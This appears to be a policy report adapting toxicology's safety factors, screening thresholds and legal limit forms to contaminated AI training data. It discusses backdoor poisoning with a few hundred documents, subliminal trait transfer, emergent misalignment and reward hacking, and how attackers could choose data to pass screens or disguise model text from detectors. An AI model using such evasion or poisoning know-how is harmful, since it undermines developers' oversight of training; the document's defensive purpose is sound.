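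The same division is much more workable for a milder harm. Du and colleagues found no significant loss of quality when an earlier model wrote 20 percent of the fine-tuning examples. Dividing by 100 gives 0.2 percent, or 12 examples in a set of 6,000. If the figure also held for pretraining, which nobody has tested, it would allow 520 million tokens in the 260-billion-token corpus, or about 310,000 documents of the same length. A developer who wants to use synthetic data might find 0.2 percent needlessly strict, but could measure and comply with it.

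### Combining factors as probabilities

Multiplying 10 by 10 assumes that the worst case for each factor occurs at the same time. The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme, IPCS, has a method that avoids this assumption by treating each factor as a range of possible values, some more probable than others. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (Chiu and Slob, 2015) sets out the approach. The resulting dose comes with a stated confidence level and a limit on the share of people affected. Aurisano and colleagues, for example, calculated doses at which, with 95 percent confidence, no more than 1 percent of people would suffer the effect.

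Suppose a production model is equally likely to be more or less sensitive than the test model, and its sensitivity is at most ten times the test model's in 95 percent of cases. If the logarithm of that ratio follows a bell curve, the ratio is lognormal with a median of 1. Suppose a second factor, such as the step from fine-tuning to pretraining, has the same distribution and is independent of the first. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, each factor has its 95 percent point at 1. Independent spreads combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the combined 95 percent point is

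√(1² + 1²) = 1.41, and 10^1.41 ≈ 26.

Dividing by 26 therefore covers 95 percent of cases, while dividing by 100 covers 99 percent. The gap widens as the number of factors grows:

| Number of factors of 10 | Simple multiplication | Divisor that covers 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 26 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 54 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 172 |

These reductions depend on the assumptions. If models that are sensitive for one reason are always sensitive for the other, combining two factors gives 100 again. If production models are typically three times as sensitive as test models, so that the first median is 3 instead of 1, the combined factor rises from 26 to 78. Martin and colleagues object that people who cite the probabilistic method as proof that 100 is too cautious often overlook how much the result depends on the chosen distributions.

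To estimate such a distribution for models, researchers would need pairs of dosing studies that differ in one respect. For model size, each pair would test the same contaminant and endpoint on a small and a large model from the same family. The ratio of the two benchmark doses would be one data point. The pairs should cover several families and contaminants. At seven doses and three runs per dose, 30 pairs would take 1,260 training runs, about four times as many as in Du and colleagues' study. Each of the other gaps would need its own set of pairs.

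*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains that an assessor with few pairs needs a larger factor, because the distribution itself is uncertain. Suppose ten pairs show exactly the spread that a factor of 10 implies. To be 95 percent confident of covering 95 percent of future cases, the assessor would need a factor of about 59, or about 22 with 30 pairs showing the same spread.

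A single lognormal curve would not fit subliminal learning, even with plenty of data, because students fall into two separate groups, those that share the teacher's weights and those that don't. Each group would need its own distribution.

### Convention or measurement

The main criticism of default factors is that they are conventions that look like measurements. Martin and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much protection a factor of 100 provides, so nobody can show that it is too strict or too lax. The criticism is stronger for training data. Renwick had some measurements of how people clear drugs, but those have no bearing on neural networks, so a developer who divides by 100 because toxicologists do would have no evidence for that number.

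Toxicologists largely accept the point. In *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026) recommend that EFSA convene an international group to re-examine the basis of the factor of 100, because it is too widely used for one agency to change alone. In the meantime they keep the factor, but let assessors depart from any default if they explain why.

The best defence of a written default is that people can check it and replace it. In 2002, EPA drafted a limit of 0.00003 mg per kilogram per day for perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel, based mainly on rat studies. Three years later the National Academy of Sciences proposed 0.0007 mg, more than twenty times as much. It used a study of 37 adults, so it needed no factor for the difference between animals and people. Because each step of the calculation was public, critics were able to object that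 the study lasted only 14 days and that four of the seven people on the lowest dose had shown a slight effect.

Factors for training data would probably need revising much more often than toxicology's. In June 2026, an assessor could have cited two papers for the view that full fine-tuning blocks subliminal learning, and set no limit for developers who use that method. An assessor who had recorded that assumption would have known which decision to reopen when Feng's results came out in July.

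## Screening untested data sources with a threshold of concern

An assessor needs a reference point to apply uncertainty factors, and getting one takes a dosing study. A developer who buys data from fifty suppliers is unlikely to run a study on each supplier's data. Toxicologists have the same problem on a much larger scale, and they use the threshold of toxicological concern (TTC) to decide which substances can be tested later.

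### How toxicologists derived the thresholds

Boobis, Brown and colleagues (2017) give two reasons for the shortage of tests in *Origin of the TTC values for compounds that are genotoxic and/or carcinogenic*. Many chemicals in use have little or no toxicity data, and laboratory instruments keep getting better at finding traces of others. Food flavourings were an early case. Serafimova, Coja and Kass (2021) report in *Application of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern (TTC) in Food Safety* that about 1,200 flavourings had little or no data in the mid-1990s, although people ate very little of each. By 2010, EFSA had used the TTC approach to evaluate more than 2,000 of the roughly 2,500 flavourings on the European market, and another 400 still needed experiments.

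The method starts by sorting chemicals by structure. In 1978, Cramer, Ford and Hall published 33 questions for assigning each chemical to one of three classes. Class I contains simple structures that the body breaks down easily. Class III contains structures that suggest toxicity or give no strong reason to presume safety, and Class II lies between them.

Munro and colleagues derived a threshold for each class in 1996. They collected 2,941 no-effect levels for 613 chemicals and kept the one for each chemical's most sensitive species, sex and endpoint. They divided levels from shorter studies by three. For each class, they then found the 5th percentile, the dose that 95 percent of the chemicals' no-effect levels exceed.

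For Class III, the 5th percentile was 0.15 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. For a 60 kg person, that is 9 mg a day, and dividing by the usual factor of 100 gives 0.09 mg, or 90 micrograms (µg). Someone who takes in less than 90 µg a day of an untested Class III chemical is unlikely to be harmed, unless the chemical is unusually potent for its class.

More, Bampidis and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach*, give the values that EFSA uses:

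| Group | µg per kg of body weight per day | µg per day for a 60 kg person |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | 30 | 1,800 |
| Class II | 9 | 540 |
| Class III | 1.5 | 90 |
| Organophosphates and carbamates (mostly pesticides) | 0.3 | 18 |
| Substances that may cause mutations or cancer by reacting with DNA | 0.0025 | 0.15 |

The value for DNA-reactive substances is 600 times lower than the one for Class III because it comes from a different calculation. Boobis and colleagues trace it to a 1987 analysis of 343 carcinogens. For each one, the analysis divided the dose that gave tumours to half the animals by 500,000 to estimate the dose with a lifetime risk of one in a million. This assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose, with no threshold below which a carcinogen is safe. At 0.0025 µg per kilogram per day, about 85 percent of the carcinogens stayed below the one-in-a-million risk. Most untested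 substances are probably not carcinogens, and if one in five is, only 3 percent of untested substances would exceed that risk.

### Substances with no generic threshold

EFSA does not apply any of these values to some groups of substances, including metals, proteins, nanomaterials and radioactive substances, because the reference data didn't represent them. It also excludes steroids and several families of very potent carcinogens, including substances similar to aflatoxin, a mould poison. Finally, EFSA excludes substances that build up in the body, such as dioxins, because a small daily intake can become a large dose.

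Without exclusions, the lowest threshold would have to be low enough to protect people against aflatoxin, and almost any trace of another substance would then fail the screen. The list of exclusions can change as evidence improves. EFSA used to exclude hydrazines, a family of nitrogen compounds, but stopped after finding that only 2 of 57 exceeded a cancer risk of one in a million at the lowest TTC.

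A mixture with some unknown ingredients can still qualify, but only if the assessor knows enough to rule out the excluded groups. The assessor can then treat all the unknown ingredients as DNA-reactive and apply the lowest threshold to their total intake. Serafimova and colleagues describe a similar rule for recycled plastic bottles. EFSA assumes that any unknown contaminant left in the plastic could damage DNA, and requires recycling to remove enough of it to keep people's intake below 0.0025 µg per kilogram per day.

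### A screen that called for more data

Alternaria moulds grow on grain, tomatoes and other crops and produce a range of toxins. *Hazard characterization of Alternaria toxins to identify data gaps* recounts that in 2011 EFSA's experts found too little toxicity data to set ordinary limits for these toxins, so they used TTC values instead. They assigned alternariol and a close relative the value for DNA-reactive substances, 2.5 nanograms per kilogram per day.

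*From Food to Humans*, a review of the toxins, cites EFSA's 2016 estimates of alternariol intake, which were 1 to 15 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day for average consumers and up to 71.6 for toddlers, almost 29 times the threshold. When intake exceeds a TTC, the assessor needs toxicity data before concluding whether the substance is doing harm at that intake.

Getting the data took years, partly because nobody was responsible for producing it. PARC, a European research partnership on chemical risks, points out that natural toxins have no manufacturer to test them. PARC's researchers eventually supplied some of the missing results. Model-written text from an unknown generator has the same problem, since no supplier will run a dosing study on it.

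EFSA's new assessment, *Alternaria toxins in food and feed*, published in November 2026, lists five of the eight toxins as capable of damaging DNA, including alternariol and its relative. Food Safety Magazine's *Articles Tagged with ''EFSA''* (2026) reports that people's exposure to some of the five exceeded the TTC for DNA-damaging substances, and that young children had the highest exposure. Exposure to two others was well below the level at which harm might occur, according to Bambridge-Sutton's *Alternaria toxins found to be genotoxic* (2026). EFSA still had too little data to say whether the eighth, tenuazonic acid, damages DNA.

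The screen worked well here because it gave the strictest value to two toxins that later proved able to damage DNA, and it directed research to them. But fifteen years later, EFSA was still comparing people's exposure with a generic threshold. A developer whose data fails a screen could often run the missing study within days.

### An illustrative scheme for data sources

A similar screen for training data would sort sources by features that a developer can know before training. The scheme below is only an illustration, without any numerical thresholds, and nobody has tested it. It uses four questions:

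- Could outsiders have altered the data?
- Do the generator and the student share a base model?
- Can the developer check every output by proof or test?
- Does the source leave an identifying mark, such as a template or an unusual topic, that the developer can't remove?

The first question determines whether the source can have a generic threshold. The second matters because a shared base model makes subliminal learning much more likely, the third because checking removes many errors, and the fourth because a mark can act as a trigger.

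| Class | Features | Example | Main known hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Different base model, checkable outputs, no mark | Mathematical proofs from another company's model, verified by a proof checker | Flaws that the check doesn't cover |
| Medium concern | Different base model, but uncheckable outputs or a mark | Health advice from another company's model | Wrong answers, emergent and conditional misalignment |
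| High concern | Shared base model | Chat written by an earlier version of the student | Subliminal learning, loss of quality from a model's own output |
| Excluded | Outsiders could have altered the data, or another reason below | Web text, datasets from anonymous uploaders | Backdoors and other poisoning |

If the developer doesn't know which model wrote a batch but can show that no outsider altered it, the batch belongs in the high-concern class. This follows EFSA's cautious treatment of unknown ingredients. Most model-written web text would fail the first question, so no generic threshold would apply to it.

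EFSA's reasons for excluding substances suggest three more exclusions. The first is any teacher with a known unwanted trait, the counterpart of a very potent carcinogen. The second is data for a loop in which each model trains on the previous one's output and developers discard the older data. Errors then build up across generations, much as dioxins build up in the body, and can lead to model collapse. The third is any kind of source missing from the reference studies. If those studies all used text, the scheme couldn't clear a set of synthetic speech recordings.

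Homeopathic learning can fall into more than one class. Clarke and colleagues' number lists came from the student's own base model, which puts them in the high-concern class. Their bird names had a similar effect without any teacher model, so a similar batch from another company's model would belong in the medium-concern class. In both experiments the effect also depended on the clean data, which screening a single source can't take into account.

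### Too few studies for a percentile

Assigning numbers to these classes would require many comparable dosing studies. By a rough count, about fifteen published papers report training otherwise identical models on several doses of a contaminant. They cover perhaps 30 to 40 contaminants, depending on how variants are counted. A thorough search would find more, but probably not hundreds.

The existing training studies are also hard to combine. Munro's chemicals had all gone through animal studies of broadly similar design, and *Developing an internal threshold of toxicological concern (iTTC)* notes that 489 of the 613 no-effect levels came from rats. The training studies used models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o and endpoints from mathematics scores to gibberish. The doses that had little or no effect in these studies include 20 percent of the training examples, 100 documents, 10 copies of a leaked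 test and 400 lists of numbers, and nobody knows how to convert these to a common unit.

Even fifteen perfectly comparable studies would be too few to estimate the 5th percentile of a class reliably. A randomly chosen source has a 95 percent chance of having a no-effect level above the true 5th percentile. The chance that all *n* sources do is 0.95ⁿ, and in that case even the lowest result is too high to serve as the 5th percentile.

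| Sources studied in the class | Chance that every result is above the true 5th percentile |
|---|---|
| 5 (fifteen studies split over three classes) | 77% |
| 15 | 46% |
| 28 (Munro's Class II) | 24% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 137 (Munro's Class I) | 0.1% |

Munro's largest class, with 448 chemicals, had about 22 below its 5th percentile, so the estimate didn't depend on one or two odd results. The Class II estimate was much weaker. It rested on so few substances that in 2012 EFSA's Scientific Committee recommended treating Class II chemicals as Class III. A later expert workshop recommended keeping Class II for now, and the 2019 guidance does so.

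Fitting a curve to the results uses more of the information than taking the lowest one, but it doesn't help much with five studies. Suppose the no-effect levels in a class are lognormal, and the spread of five results puts the estimated 5th percentile ten times below the median. To be 95 percent confident of being under the true 5th percentile, the assessor would have to choose a level about 360 times below the median.

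The choice of what to study also introduces bias. Boobis and colleagues cite a review of 400 substances that US government programmes had tested for cancer. Of the 210 that caused it, 181 were tested because someone already suspected them. AI researchers likewise tend to study contaminants that they expect to do harm, so a threshold set at a percentile of their results would probably be too strict for ordinary sources. A threshold that is too strict is safer than one that is too lenient, but it could make the screen reject nearly everything.

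Building a proper reference set with 59 sources in each of three classes, seven doses per source and three runs per dose would take 3,717 training runs, about twelve times as many as Du and colleagues used. That seems affordable for a group of laboratories if the models are small, but they would have to repeat at least part of the work for newer models.

### Do the classes predict harm?

A generic threshold is useful only if a source's class helps predict its potency. Structural classes do this for chemicals, though imperfectly. *Towards Global QSAR Model Building for Acute Toxicity* notes that no-effect levels varied considerably between the three classes. More and colleagues add that the classes' ranges overlapped in the original test, which used 81 chemicals. Software for the classification now offers five extra rules because the original questions put several quite toxic substances in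 Class I or II.

The best-supported feature in the data scheme is the shared base model, which made a very large difference to subliminal learning in Tang and colleagues' experiments. But a shared base model doesn't make every harm worse. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong trivia answers misaligned it less than training it on another model's wrong answers, so the scheme would put the less harmful batch in the higher class.

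Checkability is an even weaker criterion, because a check covers only what someone thought to test. Code with a security flaw can run correctly and pass every functional test, so the scheme would put the insecure code that led to emergent misalignment in the low-concern class. Reward-hacking examples are a harder case, because they pass their tests by definition. The scheme could require a check for each known hazard, but then many sources would no longer count as checkable.

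The medium-concern class is also too broad. It would include both health advice and untested code, although misalignment appeared at a much lower dose of wrong health advice than of insecure code. A single threshold strict enough for the advice would be stricter than necessary for the code.

In drug regulation, better evidence can justify a higher limit. The general limit for a mutagenic impurity in a medicine is 1.5 µg a day. *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* explains that the monoalkyl chloride family can have a limit of 15 µg a day, because studies of several members found acceptable intakes typically more than 30 times the general limit. Evidence about a well-studied kind of training data, such as formally verified proofs, might similarly justify a higher limit.

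Estimating exposure is the easiest requirement to meet. EFSA has to estimate what heavy consumers eat, often from diet surveys and average contamination levels. A developer who buys or generates a batch of data can count the examples and knows how many times the model will train on each. Counting is harder when the suspect text is scattered through a web corpus, but most such text would be on the exclusion list anyway.

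For now, the classes could help a developer decide what to test first. Cramer, Ford and Hall proposed their classes as a way of setting priorities, 18 years before Munro and colleagues published thresholds for them. A developer with time for ten dosing studies could start with unmarked sources that share the student's base model, then move on to marked sources from other models. This order is a judgement, and a few surprising results would justify changing it.

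### Data chosen to pass the screen

The hardest problem, which more studies would not solve, is that someone who wants to poison a model can read the screening questions and choose data that gets low-concern answers. By contrast, a chemical's structure doesn't change in response to Cramer's questions.

The percentile method assumes that an untested source resembles a random member of its class, with a 5 percent chance of being more potent than the threshold allows for. This assumption fails if an attacker can try several candidates from the class and keep the most potent. With 20 candidates, the chance that at least one falls below the 5th percentile is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, and with 59 it is 95 percent. The attacker might also invent something more potent than anything in the reference set, which the percentile gives no information about.

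Food regulators have dealt with products designed to pass a test. In 2008, Chinese milk suppliers watered down their milk and added melamine to hide it. The standard test estimated protein by measuring nitrogen, and melamine is rich in nitrogen. About 300,000 infants fell ill. The test was adequate for unadulterated milk, whose nitrogen comes mostly from protein, but it was not designed to detect fraud. Afterward, regulators began testing for melamine itself and set limits for it.

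Training data can also be tested for known contaminants, but an attacker can switch to one that nobody has studied. The illustrative scheme therefore excludes data that outsiders could have altered, however harmless the text looks. An attacker can choose a document's topic and format and lie about which model wrote it, but it is harder to change who had access to the data.

The exclusion still depends on accurate records. If an attacker works for a trusted supplier or breaks into its systems, the poisoned data can come with records that look sound and be placed in the low-concern class. A threshold based on accidental errors might then admit thousands of documents, although 250 have been enough to create a backdoor. Lowering the threshold to cover that case would make the low-concern class useless to honest suppliers, for the same reason that EFSA doesn't set its generic values low enough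 for aflatoxin.

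## Checking a corpus and writing the limit into rules

A developer can comply with a limit only if it can measure how much contaminant its data contains. For a purchased batch of answers, checking a few hundred may be enough. A web corpus is much harder to check, because the developer doesn't know which pages a model wrote, let alone which of those would do harm.

### How much of the web models write

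Many training corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million of its pages. They estimate that 24 percent of the pages archived in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. Before 2022 almost none did, and since early 2025 the share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year. The share was 30 percent on .com sites but only about 6 percent on .edu and .gov sites.

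Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated 33 percent for English-only pages, using the same archive and the same main detector, Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for text that the detector missed, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Open Pangram catches about 72 percent of fully model-written English text on a standard benchmark, and correcting at that rate would raise their estimate only to about 14 percent. The two teams also chose different cut-off scores for flagging a page, which may explain more of the difference. Until someone reconciles the two estimates, an assessor should treat either one as uncertain by a factor of about three.

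Recent pages contain more model writing than the average page. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but Pew Research Center, which published their work, notes that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date and that these aren't a random sample. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the company Graphite, which found that about half of new English-language articles since early 2025 were written mainly by models.

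All of these figures are upper bounds on exposure to contaminants in model-written text, because much of that text is probably harmless to train on.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

The share of pages that a detector flags includes false alarms and leaves out the model-written pages it missed. If *f* is the share flagged, *a* the false-alarm rate and *s* the share of model-written pages that the detector catches, then

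true share = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

The false-alarm rate has to come from human-written pages similar to those being checked. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1 percent of human-written English text in a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 percent of those in English only and 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language. Suppose it flags 25 percent of a new batch and catches 72 percent of model-written pages. If the batch is all in English, the formula gives an estimated model-written share of about 30 percent. If the pages are bilingual, it gives a negative share, so the flags are no evidence of any model-written text. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of page.

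The best detectors make far fewer false alarms. Pangram 4, a commercial product, flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, or about one in 10,000. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested its successor, Pangram 4.1, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which worked from a simple prompt. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Pangram 4.1 flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Each caught 97 percent of fully model-written documents. One member of the research team works for Pangram's maker. By the rule of three, finding no false alarms in 9,687 documents is still consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as one in 3,200.

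Detectors of model-generated text can become much less accurate when a new model appears. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts, then trained detectors on each company's older models and tested them on its newer ones. For Meta's models, the detection rate fell from above 99 percent to 3.8 percent in a single release. Running 23 detectors together, one per model, caught nearly all the rewritten abstracts but also flagged 12 percent of the human-written ones.

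Deliberate rewriting also defeats detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that a commercial tool for disguising AI text brought Pangram's average score close to zero. The correlation between the scores of Pangram and a rival detector, GPTZero, fell from 0.74 to 0.19 on recent abstracts. A supplier could use the same tool to pass off model-written text as human.

### Searching for a few bad documents

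The rule of three also gives the number of documents to check. To be 95 percent sure that contamination is below a share *p*, a developer must check about 3/*p* random documents and find no contamination. The table applies this to the 260-billion-token corpus from the backdoor experiments, which would hold about 155 million documents of average length. For the smallest numbers, it accounts for the developer not checking any document twice.

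| Contamination to rule out | Random documents to check |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 300 |
| 0.2 percent | 1,500 |
| 250 documents | 1.85 million |
| 10 documents | 40 million |
| 1 document | 147 million |

Dividing the backdoor NOAEL by 10 and by 100 gave limits of ten documents and one document. Checking for the first would therefore require reading a quarter of the corpus, and checking for the second would require reading nearly all of it, even if the checker recognises every bad document. A checker that recognises only half of them would need twice the sample for the ten-document limit, and could not rule out a single bad document with 95 percent confidence even by checking the whole corpus.

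The sample also has to be drawn at random from the whole corpus. Food inspectors who test peanuts for aflatoxin combine many small scoops from different parts of a shipment, because a few kernels can hold most of the poison. Bad documents may also come from a few websites, and a sample of a thousand pages from other sites would miss them.

False alarms make rare contamination almost impossible to measure. Suppose a detector caught all 250 poisoned documents in the corpus and had one false alarm per 10,000 clean documents. It would flag about 15,500 clean documents, or 62 for every poisoned one. If its false-alarm rate were really 1.1 in 10,000, it would flag another 1,550 clean documents, about six times the number of poisoned ones. We therefore couldn't tell from the total number of flags whether the corpus met the limit.

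The same detector would be very useful for cleaning the corpus, however. A journal that acts on a false alarm may wrongly accuse an author, but a developer who deletes all 15,750 flagged documents loses only 0.01 percent of the data. The share of bad documents that the detector misses matters much more than false alarms. If it caught 97 percent of the 250 bad documents, seven or eight would remain, which is below a limit of ten.

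Desai and colleagues measured 97 percent accuracy at recognising model-written text, but an attacker's documents need not look model-written. Nobody has shown similar accuracy at finding documents that plant an unknown backdoor. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Checking the sample of 1.85 million documents would cost about $50,000, and checking the whole corpus about $4.2 million, at Desai and colleagues' price of $27 per 1,000 documents for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Their documents averaged 751 words, and longer ones would cost more.

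### Records, watermarks and declarations

Content detectors cannot find a trait that leaves no visible sign in the data, such as the teacher model's preference for owls, so measuring exposure to it requires knowing which model produced which data.

A provenance record provides that information if someone keeps it from the start. It should name the model and version, the instructions the model received, and everyone who later edited or filtered the output. The record can include a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file so that altering the file changes the code. A matching hash shows that a batch is the one the record describes, but the description could still be false.

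Watermarks can identify the model that generated a text even when there is no record of its source. In one common design, a secret key splits the model's vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. A person writing 200 tokens would use about 100 from the favoured halves. If a passage has 140, the odds of that by chance are less than one in 100 million. In the ideal case, scanning 155 million human-written documents would produce about one false alarm, compared with 15,500 at a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. But a watermark works only if the model's operator applies it. Heavy rewriting weakens it, and code often allows too little choice of tokens to carry it.

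Supplier declarations add no technical evidence, but they make someone legally answerable for a false claim. A developer can spot-check some declarations. Desai and colleagues asked models to name the company behind stories, news articles and opinion pieces that 34 models had written. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98 percent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. That could expose a supplier who hides that a batch came from the developer's own models, whose output is more likely to pass on hidden traits. But no model they tested was right for more than 35 percent of the texts from the other eight companies, and the method would probably fail on lists of numbers.

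### Who sets a legal limit, and in what form

In chemical law, the scientists who assess a substance often don't set the legal limit. EFSA publishes scientific opinions on contaminants in food, and the European Commission and member states then decide how much the law allows. They can consider what farmers and manufacturers are able to achieve.

In the United States, EPA does both jobs for drinking water but publishes a separate health goal and legal limit, so anyone can see how much of the limit is science and how much is a judgement about cost. Its health goal for arsenic is zero, because arsenic causes cancer and EPA did not establish a safe dose. Its legal limit is 10 micrograms per litre. EPA judged that water systems could feasibly reach 3, but decided that the benefits of going below 10 did not justify the cost.

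A developer could have one team report the benchmark dose and its uncertainty, and a different group decide what rate of harm is acceptable. Otherwise, people who want to use a batch may favour whichever curve lets them use more of it.

Limits can also take different forms. The arsenic limit is a ceiling that water suppliers must not exceed. For lead, which mostly enters water from pipes, US law has used an action level since 1991. Under the original rule, if more than a tenth of sampled taps exceeded 15 parts per billion, the supplier had to take steps such as treating the water to make it less corrosive.

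Acrylamide is a probable carcinogen that forms when starchy food is fried or baked. EU law requires food businesses to follow listed practices to keep acrylamide levels as low as reasonably achievable. The law also gives benchmark levels, such as 500 micrograms per kilogram for chips. A business that exceeds one has to review its practices but may still sell the food.

These forms would suit different hazards in training data:

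| Hazard | Suitable form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lower scores from unfiltered model-written examples | Ceiling on their share | The developer can count them, and the loss grows gradually |
| Wrong answers in a purchased batch | Ceiling on share and count | A modest sample can measure the error rate |
| Backdoors | Investigation after one confirmed poisoned document | Tolerable counts are too low to measure, and one find suggests there are more |
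| Unidentified model-written text in a web corpus | Duty to reduce | Nobody can remove it all or measure it precisely |
| Output of a teacher with a known unwanted trait | Ban | The developer can leave it out |

### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets its strictest data rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their training data must be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors, and their developers must take suitable measures against data poisoning. Developers of general-purpose models must document where their training data came from and publish a summary of the data. The Act also requires companies whose systems generate text to mark the output in a machine-readable way where technically feasible, which would help others trace where text came from. None of these provisions specifies what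 share of bad data is tolerable.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models, agree to define measurable tiers for most major risks, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may also consider its tendencies. Misalignment is a tendency, so a developer could follow this part of the Code without setting a number for it.

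Signatories must also apply a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for risks that grow after the assessment, tests that fail to reveal what a model can do, and safeguards that people bypass. It serves much the same purpose as uncertainty factors, but the Code sets no default size. Developers must explain their margin to the EU's AI Office and describe foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. For a limit on training data, those conditions could include a new base model, a higher learning rate or a different set of trusted data.

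The European Commission's Code is less specific about training data itself. It suggests reviewing data for signs of poisoning and gives filtering as an example of a safety measure. It also lists checking training data for "indications of tampering" as a way to reduce the risk of sabotage, and a developer who skips this check must achieve the same aim another way. The Code gives no sample size. If 250 documents in a corpus of 155 million were poisoned, a developer who checked 300 at random would have more than a 99.9 percent chance of missing all of them.

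The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), also voluntary, names data poisoning as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software. China's standard does set a numerical limit of 5 percent on illegal or "unhealthy" content, and a developer can use a small sample to check whether a corpus meets it.

Developers' own frameworks mostly describe dangerous abilities in words. A comparison of 2025 versions by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found numerical thresholds mainly at xAI. xAI aimed to keep its models' rate of answering restricted questions about biology and chemistry below 1 in 20, and their rate of dishonesty on a test called MASK below 1 in 2. In toxicology's terms, these thresholds limit the endpoint, which is the measured effect. None of the thresholds in the comparison limits the dose of bad data in training.

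### Lessons from food and drug regulation

In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that their products meet the standard. Inspectors check compliance initially and again later. AI companies mainly govern themselves, and Özcan describes their warning signs and planned responses as loosely defined.

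If training data were regulated the way medicines are, the burden of proof would be on the developer. The developer would run the dosing study and show that its corpus was below the limit, and an outside body would check both. A regulator could object to a batch without first proving that it was harmful.

That approach works best when scientists agree on how to measure the harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about advanced AI and attribute this to the pace of technical change. They also warn that some new safety practices fit poorly with established risk management, in which an organisation decides what risk it will accept before it analyses a particular hazard. A developer would get that order wrong if it ran the dosing study first and then chose a benchmark response that its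 data happened to meet.

### The case for and against numbers

A numerical limit is useful mainly because outsiders can check it. Two developers can both say they took reasonable steps to remove harmful data after doing very different amounts of work. If they instead say that no more than 0.2 percent of a batch is contaminated, an auditor can test the claim by checking 1,500 random examples. The auditor can also compare the two developers, as long as both define the contaminant the same way.

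Developers may also try to meet a numeric limit by diluting bad data until it falls just under the line. EU food law forbids businesses to mix food that exceeds a limit with food that complies. A rule on training data could likewise apply the limit to each batch before mixing. The developer would still have to test the final mixture, because dilution can strengthen some traits.

A numerical limit can look more certain than the evidence behind it. For unsafe images, the benchmark dose varied more than tenfold with the choice of curve, and a rule that gave only one figure would hide that. Publishing the range with the limit and rounding the limit to one significant figure would both help. Replacing the number with vague wording wouldn't remove the uncertainty, and it would make disagreements about the size of the risk harder to notice.

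The most serious objection is that the number may soon be out of date. One example is the AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter write that this threshold may have been appropriate when it covered a handful of models. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cite estimates that the threshold will cover hundreds of models within a few years.

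They recommend reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years. That would be too slow for a limit that depends on a detector, since Nakajima and Mizuno saw detection collapse from one release to the next. It would be safer for a limit on training data to lapse whenever the developer changes the base model or the training method, or when a new generator appears that the detector hasn't been tested on. The developer would then have to repeat at least part of the dosing study or the detector test before using the limit again. A company that releases a model every few weeks would find this expensive and would probably press for a fixed number.
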